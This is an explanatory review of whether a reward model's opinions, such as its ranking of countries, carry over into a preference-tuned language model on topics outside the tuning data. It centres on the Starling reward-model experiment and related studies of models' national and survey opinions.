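# Do reward models change a language model's opinions on topics outside the preference data?

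## How preference tuning works, and what counts as an out-of-distribution question

Preference tuning is a training stage in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that people, or AI models acting as judges, rate as better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then generates many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the tone and helpfulness of chat assistants comes from this stage. But a reward model scores any text, including a sentence about a religion, a politician or a foreign country. It in effect has an opinion if it regularly scores praise of one country above praise of another.

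In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) raised the question of whether a reward model's opinions pass into the tuned language model on topics the tuning never touched. They did so after finding that tuning a language model with an opinionated reward model did not give it the reward model's opinions of countries. This section uses one of their test questions as its example, "Which country has the best flag?" They took it from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit and paired it with a template answer that accepts any country's name, "{country} has the best flag, in my opinion".

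The flag question tests opinion because it has no correct answer. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes whether a country should stop immigration, which is a normative question, from the current rate of immigration, which is a factual one. The paper sorts answers to policy questions by stance (support, neutral or oppose). For the flag question, comparing probabilities is enough. A model favours Japan's flag over Brazil's if it is more likely to answer "Japan" than "Brazil", and "opinion" here means only this kind of preference.

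### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the answer. Pretraining starts from random parameters and adjusts them until the model predicts a large collection of documents well. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*).

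The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" It might likewise follow the flag question with more forum questions or a thread of replies. Even so, the documents it trained on have already made some countries' names more likely than others in those replies.

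Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good example answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to make those answers more probable. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, but the data are now questions followed by answers. SFT teaches the model the answer format that later stages depend on. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, always ran SFT first in their experiments on survey opinions, because a model that does not put an option number where the answer belongs cannot be tuned further or evaluated.

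Preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model. RLHF uses two datasets, which Zeng and colleagues distinguish in their notation. The preference dataset, which trains the reward model, holds prompts with two answers each and a record of which answer was preferred. The prompt dataset holds only prompts, since the language model writes its own answers during tuning. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT paper does not document whether any prompts were used in both stages.

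Many training recipes now also include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct, replaces the reward model. The prompts for this stage can be very narrow. Lambert notes, for example, that the open model Tülu 3 went through reinforcement learning on maths prompts only. Some 2026 recipes also train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Preference tuning remains the component in which a learned judge of quality shapes the model.

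### Training a reward model from pairs of answers

A reward model is itself a language model, commonly a copy of the SFT model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, the researchers took their supervised model and added a randomly initialised layer that produced the score. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. The training data contain no scores, only choices between answers, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b:

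P(a beats b | x) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a reward model gives "Japan has the best flag, in my opinion" a score of 2.0 and the same sentence about Brazil a score of 0.5 (both numbers are invented). The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge would choose Japan 82% of the time. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. If the judge chose Japan, the loss is 0.20. If the judge chose Brazil, the loss is 1.70, and training corrects the score difference about four and a half times as strongly (0.82 against 0.18). Over many thousands of pairs, training moves the scores toward the values that best predict the recorded choices.

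This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 82%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and scores for answers to different prompts are not directly comparable. Elle (2025) argues in *Reward Model Perspectives* that any two reward models with the same rankings would produce the same tuned model. That seems too strong, because gaps of 1.5 and 0.1 rank the two flags the same way, but a training method that uses the size of the scores will change the model much more when the gap is 1.5.

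### How preferences reach the language model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic reinforcement learning method for this step. The current language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An additional network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in an answer. The difference between the reward obtained and the reward expected is the advantage, A. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the answer was sampled, PPO maximises

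min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a good token that has already become more than 20% likelier gets no further push from that batch.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function and instead compares answers with one another. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four answers about flags score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. If all four answers were identical, their scores would be equal and the prompt would contribute no reward signal. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO also has less signal to learn from when most of the sampled answers pick the same option.

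Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor freshly sampled answers. It works from the preference pairs directly, using the log-ratio of each answer: the logarithm of its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model, the fixed copy from which tuning began. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer])

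The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Lambert stresses that DPO therefore fits a reward model, which exists only implicitly in the language model's changed probabilities.

The β in that formula comes from the KL penalty, which penalises the tuned model for differing from the reference model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) Reinforcement learning with this penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the average log-ratio of the tuned model's answers. If tuning raises the probability of "Japan" from 10% to 20%, its log-ratio is log 2, or 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.07 from the reward for each such answer. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model.

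The penalty exists because reward models make mistakes, and without it, optimisation can find text that scores highly but reads as gibberish. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* uses the penalty both to keep the model's answers varied and to keep them similar to the answers the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. But Lambert reports that many developers switch the penalty off when they train models for reasoning.

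### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

An out-of-distribution question differs from the training data, but the term is vague unless one specifies which data and how the question differs from them. Ryan and colleagues use it for questions about countries that "don't show up in the preference-tuning process". But that process has two datasets, and a topic can be missing from either.

A question's topic may be missing from the reward model's training data. For example, the judges may never have compared two answers about flags, or about countries at all. The reward model will still score such answers, because it is built on a language model and computes a number for any text it receives. Those scores could consistently put Japan above Brazil across many questions, because of associations left over from pretraining or a general preference learned from other comparisons.

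The topic may instead be missing from the prompts used to tune the language model. During tuning, the reward model scores only the language model's answers to those prompts. If they all ask for Python code or cover letters, the reward model never scores a sentence about countries, so no update uses its ranking of countries, even if that ranking is consistent and based on thousands of human comparisons.

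A topic can also be missing from the reward model's training data but present in the prompts used to train the language model. For example, the reward model's data might never mention flags, while many of the prompts ask about them. The language model would then train directly on whatever ranking of answers the reward model extrapolates. A shift in its opinion about flags would be the ordinary effect of reinforcement learning, even if little evidence supported that ranking.

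DPO blurs the distinction between preference data and practice material because it uses the same pairs for both, so a topic missing from one is missing from the other. Whoever judged the pairs is then the closest equivalent to a reward model with opinions. For three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, GPT-4 supplied the feedback. It could well have had opinions about flags that it never expressed because no pair called for them.

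Finally, a question can have a familiar topic but a new format. A reward model trained on paragraphs can score the bare answer "(B)", but the score may reflect the answer's brevity more than the option it names. Ryan and colleagues considered reward models a poor fit for multiple-choice tests for this reason and used whole sentences naming a country. Elle, by contrast, turned survey questions into multiple-choice items and had reward models score every option. Language models have a similar weakness, as shown by their need for SFT before a numbered survey. When both topic and format are unfamiliar, finding no change in opinion is hard to interpret, because the format alone could have hidden a change.

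(Engineers also use the term for the wording of answers. When *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) credits the KL penalty with keeping samples "in-distribution" for the reward model, it means that the answers still resemble normal text. A fluent sentence about flags passes that test whatever the prompts were about.)

From here on, a question is covered if its content appears in the data used to tune the language model, even in different words, and uncovered otherwise. Liu and colleagues split a set of survey questions in two, trained only on 25 rewordings of each question in one half, and called that half covered even though the original wordings never appeared in training. The uncovered half came from the same surveys, had the same format, and divided the same demographic groups. It was much closer to the training data than the flag question is to a set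 of Python exercises, so uncovered questions can vary widely in how far they are from the training data.

It can also be hard to tell whether tuning covered a topic. A prompt asking for holiday ideas does not mention flags or rank countries, but the answers will name countries, and the reward model will score those answers. Strictly, a topic is uncovered only if it is missing from both the prompts and the answers produced in tuning. Outsiders cannot check even the prompts for some models, such as Llama 2 Chat, which was used in the country experiment, because the preference data are proprietary.

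### The question, stated precisely

If a reward model has a preference on topic T but the tuning prompts omit T, does the tuned model's opinion on T move towards that preference?

Preference tuning could plausibly change opinions on T or leave them alone. None of the updates involve T, which suggests that opinions on it should stay as pretraining and SFT left them. But the same parameters produce answers about both Python and flags, so a change made to improve answers about one could alter answers about the other.

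To make "move towards" exact, let x be a question on T, and let a and b be two answers with r(x, a) > r(x, b). Transfer means that, on average over many such questions, the log-ratio of a exceeds that of b, so tuning has raised the odds of a relative to b.

Suppose the reference model answers "Japan" 12% of the time and "Brazil" 15%, and the tuned model 16% and 14%. The log-ratios are 0.29 for Japan and −0.07 for Brazil, so the opinion has moved towards a reward model that favours Japan. The definition concerns movement, which can differ from agreement. A model that goes from 5% Japan and 20% Brazil to 8% and 18% has moved in the same direction, although it still favours Brazil. A model that answers "Japan" 30% of the time and "Brazil" 10% both before and after tuning agrees with the reward model, but tuning has not changed its opinion.

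## The Starling experiment: a reward model's views of countries that the tuned model did not adopt

In November 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released a reward model, Starling RM, and a chat model, Starling LM, which they tuned with it. Because both models are public, outsiders can compare their opinions. Ryan and colleagues compared their opinions about countries as part of a wider study of how SFT and preference tuning affect a model's handling of English dialects, other languages and survey questions.

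When asked "Where are you from?", the answer "I am from {country}" got a higher score from Starling RM if the country was Western and English-speaking, and a lower one for many countries in the Middle East and Africa. The answers are equally helpful, so the difference looks like a preference between countries. But the result from a single sentence could be a fluke, so a larger test followed.

### A test with 554 questions and 181 countries

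Ryan and colleagues searched r/AskReddit for the phrases "Which Country", "What Country", "Best Country" and "Worst Country", and found 957 questions. They dropped duplicates, questions with a strictly factual answer and questions that a country's name could not answer, which left 554. Two of the researchers independently marked each question as positive or negative, according to whether the answer reflects well or badly on the country it names. For example, "Which country has the best flag?" is positive and "Which country do you never want to visit?" is negative. The two disagreed on only ten questions, and the final set had 323 positive and 231 negative questions.

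ChatGPT then wrote an answer template for each question, and the researchers checked the templates by hand. About 62% of the questions concern general preferences, tourism or quality of life. Only 21 are about aesthetics, the category that includes flags. A few call for a prediction or an assessment more than a personal preference, such as "Which country will start WW3?" and "What is the worst-governed country in the world?"

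For each question, the researchers filled the template with 181 countries, all with more than 250,000 inhabitants, and had Starling RM score the resulting sentences, which produced about 100,000 scores in total. Because scores are not comparable across questions, the researchers ranked the countries within each question, from 1 for the highest score to 181 for the lowest. They reversed the order for negative questions, so the country that scored highest in "{country} has the worst cuisine" received rank 181. They then ordered the countries by their mean rank over all 554 questions.

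### How strong the reward model's preference was

In 2017 and again in 2023, the polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 US adults how favourably they viewed various foreign countries. Ryan and colleagues compared Starling RM's ranking of 21 countries with Gallup's, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll. The UK, Canada, Japan and France were the top four in all three rankings, in slightly different orders, and North Korea was always last.

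Starling RM's full ranking of 181 countries looks less like American opinion. The USA is second, but Morocco is first, Botswana fifth and Senegal seventh. Canada, one of the countries Americans rate most favourably in Gallup's polling, is only 49th. Germany is 117th, two places below Jordan. At the bottom are the Central African Republic, Turkmenistan, North Korea and Western Sahara. The high correlations therefore describe how Starling RM orders the small set of countries that Gallup asked Americans about, and are little evidence of how it orders the other 160.

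Ryan and colleagues also calculate that 72.7% of the world's population lives in the bottom 60% of countries on the list. India, ranked 80th, accounts for much of that figure. The bottom 60% begins at 73rd, so the figure would have been considerably lower if India had ranked only eight places higher.

The mean ranks give a better idea of how strong the preference was. If Starling RM had ordered the countries at random on every question, each country's mean rank would be close to 91. The UK's was 67.6, France's 78.1, India's 84.4, Russia's 113.9 and North Korea's 152.1. On an average question, a country beats a share of the other countries equal to (181 − mean rank) / 180, which is 63% for the UK, 57% for France, 37% for Russia and 16% for North Korea. Starling RM thus had a strong preference against North Korea but only a moderate one for the UK, with many exceptions. These differences are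 too large to be chance, because with 554 independent questions, random ordering would typically move a mean rank by only about two places.

Reversing the ranks on negative questions also helps rule out a simpler explanation, that Starling RM gives some names high scores regardless of the sentence. A country whose name always scored highest would rank 1st on the 323 positive questions and 181st on the 231 negative ones, for a mean rank of about 76. A country whose name always scored lowest would average about 106. The UK and North Korea lie outside that range, so their scores must depend partly on whether the sentence is favourable. Japan (77.2) and France lie inside it, so the name alone could in principle explain their positions.

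### The comparison with nine language models

A language model does not output a score for an answer, so Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. A country ranks higher if the model finds the sentence with its name less surprising. (Perplexity is an imperfect measure of opinion, since it also reflects how common a name is.) They did this for nine models with 7 billion parameters each, from two families:

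| Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | not released | Llama 2 Chat | people |
| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | GPT-4 |
| Mistral | Mistral SFT | Zephyr | GPT-4 |
| Mistral | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling LM | GPT-4 |

The rankings depended mainly on the base model. Those of Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and the two Tülu models correlated highly with one another, and so did those of Mistral and the four models built on it. Starling RM's ranking correlated poorly with all nine, including that of Starling LM, the model it was used to tune.

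Ryan and colleagues concluded that "the pre-training data defines the model behavior on out-of-distribution preferences". Their reasoning has these steps:

1. Starling RM ranks countries consistently, and in an order close to American opinion for the countries in Gallup's polls.
2. Preference tuning trained Starling LM to produce answers that Starling RM scores highly.
3. Starling LM nevertheless ranks countries much as Mistral and OpenChat 3.5 do, and not as Starling RM does.
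4. The reward model's ranking of countries therefore did not pass into the tuned model.
5. The likely reason is that opinionated questions about countries did not come up during preference tuning.
6. In general, then, a reward model does not influence opinions on topics outside the tuning data, and the model keeps those of its base model.

The experiment is good evidence against a large effect. If preference tuning routinely copied all of a reward model's views into the language model, Starling LM's ranking should have moved well away from OpenChat's and towards Starling RM's, but it did not. There is much less evidence for the explanation in step 5 and the general rule in step 6.

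### Problems with the inference

Comparing the models' rankings can miss a small shift towards the reward model's views. Suppose OpenChat's scores for countries are unrelated to Starling RM's, and tuning adds a shift in the reward model's direction that is one fifth as large as the existing differences between countries. The tuned model's scores would then have a correlation of 0.98 with OpenChat's and only 0.20 with Starling RM's. A chart of these correlations would appear to show no influence, although every country's score would have moved in the direction the reward model favours. One could detect such a shift by correlating the change in each country's score from OpenChat to Starling LM with Starling RM's ranking. Both models are public, so this would be easy to do.

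The reward model's origin raises another doubt. Zhu, Frick and colleagues built it from Llama 2 7B Chat (model card, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*), but they built the tuned model from OpenChat 3.5, which is based on Mistral (model card, *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*). Reward models can inherit values from the language models they are built on, so Starling RM may have inherited views from Llama 2 that Mistral never had.

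But Starling RM's ranking also correlated poorly with that of its own parent, Llama 2 Chat. Training on preferences may have thoroughly rearranged the parent's views of countries, or reward scores and perplexity may measure such different things that even closely related models' rankings would differ. In the second case, the poor correlation with Starling LM is weak evidence that the reward model failed to influence it, because we would expect a poor correlation either way. The high correlations within each family can't show which explanation is right, because they all compare perplexity with perplexity. If perplexity depends mainly on how common each country's name is, those rankings would stay the same even if a model's opinions changed.

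The claim that country questions were out-of-distribution is also an assumption. Starling RM learned from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked several answers to each prompt. Ryan and colleagues do not report searching Nectar for questions about countries. They say only that if such questions do not show up in preference tuning, the reward signal does not steer the model. Nectar may include a few, since on both cards Zhu and colleagues thank the providers of LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, two large collections of real conversations with chatbots, and people often ask chatbots about countries. Starling LM would still have kept its family's ranking, but the explanation would change, because the reward model would have failed to shift opinions on a topic that the tuning did cover, if only thinly.

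Starling's preference tuning may also have been too light to change much of anything. On the tuned model's card, Zhu and colleagues report that the score on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, rose from 7.81 for OpenChat 3.5 to 8.09 for Starling LM. The score on the knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 64.3 to 63.9. In Ryan and colleagues' own test of English dialects, the differences between OpenChat and Starling LM were not statistically significant. A tuning run with such modest effects on the things it was supposed to improve is not a demanding test of whether tuning can change opinions about flags. (The card names the training method as advantage-induced policy alignment, an alternative to PPO, whereas Ryan and colleagues list PPO. The difference probably matters little here, since both methods optimise the reward model's scores on the prompts used in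 tuning.)

Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 DPO and Zephyr offer limited support. They also kept their families' rankings of countries after preference tuning with other data and, in Llama 2 Chat's case, with human feedback. But the comparison's only reward model was Starling RM, which was not used to tune them. Meta did not release the reward models used for Llama 2 Chat, and DPO has no separate reward model. If the people or the GPT-4 judge that supplied the preferences would rank countries roughly as the base model does, the tuned model's ranking would have stayed the same even if theirs had transferred completely.

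The case for step 6 therefore rests on one reward model and one tuned model. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they used released checkpoints and could not test individual changes to the training procedure, and they leave causal experiments to later work. A controlled experiment would tune two copies of one SFT model on the same prompts, each with a different reward model, and compare the results. The two reward models would rank countries in opposite orders.

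### The same study found a shift towards American opinion on surveys

Ryan and colleagues also measured whether post-training brings models closer to the opinions of people in particular countries. They used GlobalOpinionsQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from international surveys on topics such as politics, religion and technology. The dataset includes the distribution of answers in each country surveyed. They picked the USA, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia to represent seven regions, and kept the 245 questions that had data for all seven countries. One question was whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In Jordan, 86% of respondents called it unacceptable, compared with 16% in the USA.

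For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with the shares of people in each country who chose them. They measured agreement as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They then looked at the gap between a model's agreement with the USA and its agreement with each other country.

Llama 2 agreed more with Americans than with Jordanians by 0.3% and than with Chinese people by 1.4%. In Llama 2 Chat, these gaps grew to 4.5% and 3.1%. Llama 2 agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans by 2.5%, while Llama 2 Chat agreed more with Americans by 3.5%. The other chat models showed similar trends, and all of them switched from agreeing more with Nigerians to agreeing more with Americans. Agreement with Germans and Australians relative to Americans did not change significantly.

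Post-training changed the model's opinions here but not in the Starling experiment, because the two experiments measure different things. The Starling experiment measured opinions about countries, such as whether the model likes a country's flag, while this one measured how much the model agrees with a country's people on topics such as alcohol. The survey topics are also more likely to have been covered in post-training. Religion, politics and ethics are common topics in chat data, and a model can learn an American style of answering questions about them from data that never compares countries.

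The two experiments also compare different stages. The survey gaps run from the base model to the finished chat model, so they include SFT, whereas the Starling comparison tests the reward model specifically. SFT could account for much of the survey shift, perhaps all of it in some models. Meta has not released the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so one cannot tell how much of its change came from SFT and how much from preference tuning. A Stanford AI Lab summary of the research attributes the shift towards American opinion to both. But Ryan and colleagues also tested Yi-6B-Chat, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI that went through SFT but no preference tuning. It too moved away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion relative to American opinion, so the effect can occur without a reward model.

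Their dialect test, in which models guessed the secret word in transcripts of a word game, suggests a similar difference between the two stages. SFT raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3% on American English and 15.2% on Indian English, while preference tuning had far smaller effects.

The survey result shows that the conclusion about pretraining is too broad if it is meant to cover everything that comes after pretraining. The Starling experiment still supports the narrower finding that preference tuning with Starling RM did not give Starling LM the reward model's ranking of countries. Any link between the two results is speculative. Starling RM's ranking resembled American opinion, and the chat models moved towards American opinion, but nobody scored the survey answers with Starling RM, so it is unknown whether the reward model favoured the American ones.

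### Later measurements of models and countries

Later research confirms that chat models agree more with some countries than others. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with people in 66 countries, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each model to state what percentage it would give to each option, rather than reading its internal probabilities. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the USA and 0.895 with Chile, but 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. It was no closer to Chinese opinion than the American model GPT-5. When asked in English, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.817 with China and GPT-5 scored 0.835. Asking in Chinese raised these scores to 0.850 and 0.860.

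A model may agree closely with a country only because that country's opinions are near the world average, so almost any moderate set of answers would be close to them. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu used the average human answer as a baseline, DeepSeek-R1's agreement with the USA was about what the baseline predicted, while its agreement with Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia was lower than predicted despite high raw scores. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found a related pattern when models simulated the answers of people in each country. The models were more accurate for Australia, North America and Europe than for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. That task measures models' knowledge of other people's opinions more than the models' own opinions.

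Attitudes about countries, the subject of the Starling test, vary more with the question. The closest later equivalent to the AskReddit questions is *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026), an audit that used 20.3 million questions to make GPT-4o-mini choose between two places, such as whether Germany or Brazil has smarter people. According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), the model tended to pick the USA, Western Europe and parts of East Asia as "better", "smarter" or "happier", while large parts of Africa and the Middle East were far more likely to come last.

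But *Need or Reputation?* (2026) found nearly the reverse when models chose between countries. GPT, Gemini and Claude chose Ethiopia, Rwanda, Uganda and many other low-income countries in all or almost all comparisons, while Monaco and Liechtenstein were among the richer countries they chose least often. A model can evidently rate a country low on happiness and still favour it when the decision seems to be about need. Averaging a country's rank over 554 questions of many kinds hides such differences.

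On international politics, several models tend to favour Western powers. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models two national accounts of each of 109 historical events, without naming the countries behind them. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Chinese one 81% of the time, and the Russian model GigaChat-Max did so 71% of the time. When the researchers labelled each account with its country, GigaChat's figure fell to 14%, and it mostly rated the two accounts equally correct. The USA-China comparison includes only 14 events, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the developers' nationalities don't easily explain why both models preferred the unlabelled American accounts.

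Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, used UN Security Council records. In one test, they falsely told models that a resolution had failed because of a veto and asked which permanent member had probably cast it. The models' answers concentrated on Russia. Across five tests, the four models, including the Chinese model Qwen3-30B, generally portrayed China and Russia as more obstructive, and the USA, the UK and France as more supportive, than was justified by the reference points, which for most tests came from the countries' actual votes.

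None of these studies follows a model through training, so they cannot show where an attitude came from. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) offers indirect evidence that pretraining is a source. In three models, answers leaned more towards Russia in the languages of countries where the public viewed Russia more favourably (correlation 0.57) and the government gave Ukraine less aid relative to GDP (−0.71). Differences in the text available in each language are a natural explanation, but these correlations do not establish it.

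*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that pretraining fixes a model's views of countries. Bladon and Bent compared base and chat versions of seven models from seven developers, using 79 invented incidents between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. They made each model choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably, and they balanced the countries' roles and the order of their names. They kept the 31 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced opposite answers, as a real preference should.

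Preferences here are in log-odds, where 0 means no preference and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a country. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China, between −0.73 and −0.15. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 to +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly favourable. Qwen also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland. When Qwen wrote a short explanation before answering, its preference fell to +0.84 and its final choices were split almost evenly.

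This seems to conflict with Ryan and colleagues' finding that country rankings barely changed after pretraining. The studies' different measures may explain part of the conflict. A forced choice between "A" and "B" works only if the model tends to answer with one of those letters, and the base version of Mistral, the only base model both studies tested, gave them a combined probability of only 0.04%. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that other base models could also have preferences that this format does not reveal. Qwen is the best evidence against that explanation, because its base model answered in the required format and still showed no clear preference.

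Even so, the Qwen result does not show that a reward model changed opinions on questions outside the preference data. Qwen's developers have not published enough about their data to tell whether post-training included questions about China, and outside researchers cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Bladon and Bent suggest repeating the test on models such as OLMo, whose developers release checkpoints from each stage of training.

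## How opinions are measured in reward models and language models, and how transfer is detected

Every method of measuring a model's opinions misses some kinds of change. To test for transfer, researchers must measure the reward model's opinions, and the language model's opinions before and after tuning, in ways that make the results comparable.

### Scores from a reward model

The simplest method is to score the same sentence with different names filled in, as Ryan and colleagues did with country names on Starling RM. Only the name varies, so any difference in score must come from it. But they kept only the ranks, which discards the size of the differences. A country ranks one place above the next whether its score is higher by 0.01 or by 3.

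Researchers also have to decide what a high score means. The AskReddit set includes "Which country do you know absolutely nothing about?" as a negative question. A high score for "I know absolutely nothing about Bhutan" therefore counts as a negative opinion of Bhutan, although the reward model may have given that score only because the answer is believable.

Survey questions have several answer options, and Elle had seven reward models, including Starling RM, score every one. A softmax then turns the scores into shares:

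P(a | q) = exp r(q, a) / Σ exp r(q, c)

The sum runs over all options c. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 become 55%, 20%, 12% and 12%, which researchers can compare with the shares of people who chose each option.

Doubling the scores changes these shares to 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. Two reward models with the same ranking can thus appear to have a firm view and an ambivalent one, only because their scores are on different scales. Differences in scale may partly explain Elle's finding that agreement with people varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models, where 1 is a perfect match. Reward models were more consistent in which groups they agreed with most,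 with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models on US survey questions.

### The probability of a fixed sentence

Perplexity, which the country comparison used to rank names, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token.

How often a name appears in pretraining data affects the result, whatever the sentence says about it. France appears far more often than Kyrgyzstan, so a model will probably assign a higher probability to both "France has the best cuisine" and "France has the worst cuisine" than to the same sentences about Kyrgyzstan.

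The number of tokens in a name can have the opposite effect. Suppose "France" is one token with a log-probability of −4, and "Kyrgyzstan" is four tokens with a total of −9, mostly from the first token because the rest of the name is easy to predict after it. Suppose the other nine tokens of the sentence add −18 in both cases. The sentence with "France" averages −22/10 = −2.2 per token, a perplexity of 9.0, and the one with "Kyrgyzstan" averages −27/13 = −2.08, a perplexity of 8.0. Kyrgyzstan ranks higher because its perplexity is lower, although the model is about 150 times less likely to produce its name.

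Inverting the ranks on negative questions would cancel about five sixths of any advantage a name gets from its frequency or length, because the set has nearly as many negative questions as positive ones. But Ryan and colleagues describe the inversion only for the reward model, so it is unclear whether they applied it to the language models. If they did not, the language models' rankings may mostly reflect how common and how long the names are.

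A cleaner design would pair each positive sentence with an otherwise identical negative one and subtract one log-probability from the other. This would largely cancel the effects of the name's frequency and length, and the remaining difference would depend on whether the model associates France with the best cuisine or the worst.

### Survey answers and distances between distributions

Multiple-choice surveys avoid the problem of names, because the model only has to produce a letter, and they come with human answers for comparison. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 US demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. They put each question and its lettered options into the prompt and read the probability of each letter as the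 next token. They set aside the option to refuse, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1, and compared the result with the share of people who chose each option.

Most of these options have an order, and the comparison should account for it. Suppose everyone surveyed answers "A great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "Not at all". A model that always answers "A fair amount" is one step away, and a model that always answers "Not at all" is three steps away. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement of probability, measured as share times steps, that turns one distribution into the other. Santurkar and colleagues divide it by the largest possible value, here 3, and subtract the result from 1. The two models then score 0.67 and 0, whereas a measure that ignores order would give them the same score.

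For options without an order, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon distance. It compares two distributions P and Q with their midpoint M:

distance = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)]

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over the options. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used 1 minus this distance for GlobalOpinionsQA, which they compiled from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The Anthropic model they tested gave "A strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If these were the only two options, the model would score about 0.55 with the USA and 0.22 with Russia (using logarithms to base 2).

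Ryan and colleagues report using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which leaves out the square root. On the same answers, 1 minus the divergence would be 0.79 and 0.40, so agreement figures from papers that use different versions of the measure are not comparable.

More seriously, agreement scores mix a model's opinion with its confidence. In Santurkar and colleagues' results, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. A later model tuned with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-003, scored 0.661 and 0.711. It agreed less with both groups, probably in part because it put nearly all its probability on single answers, for example giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The gap between the groups is a better indicator of political direction, and it went from almost nothing to 0.05 in favour of the very liberal.

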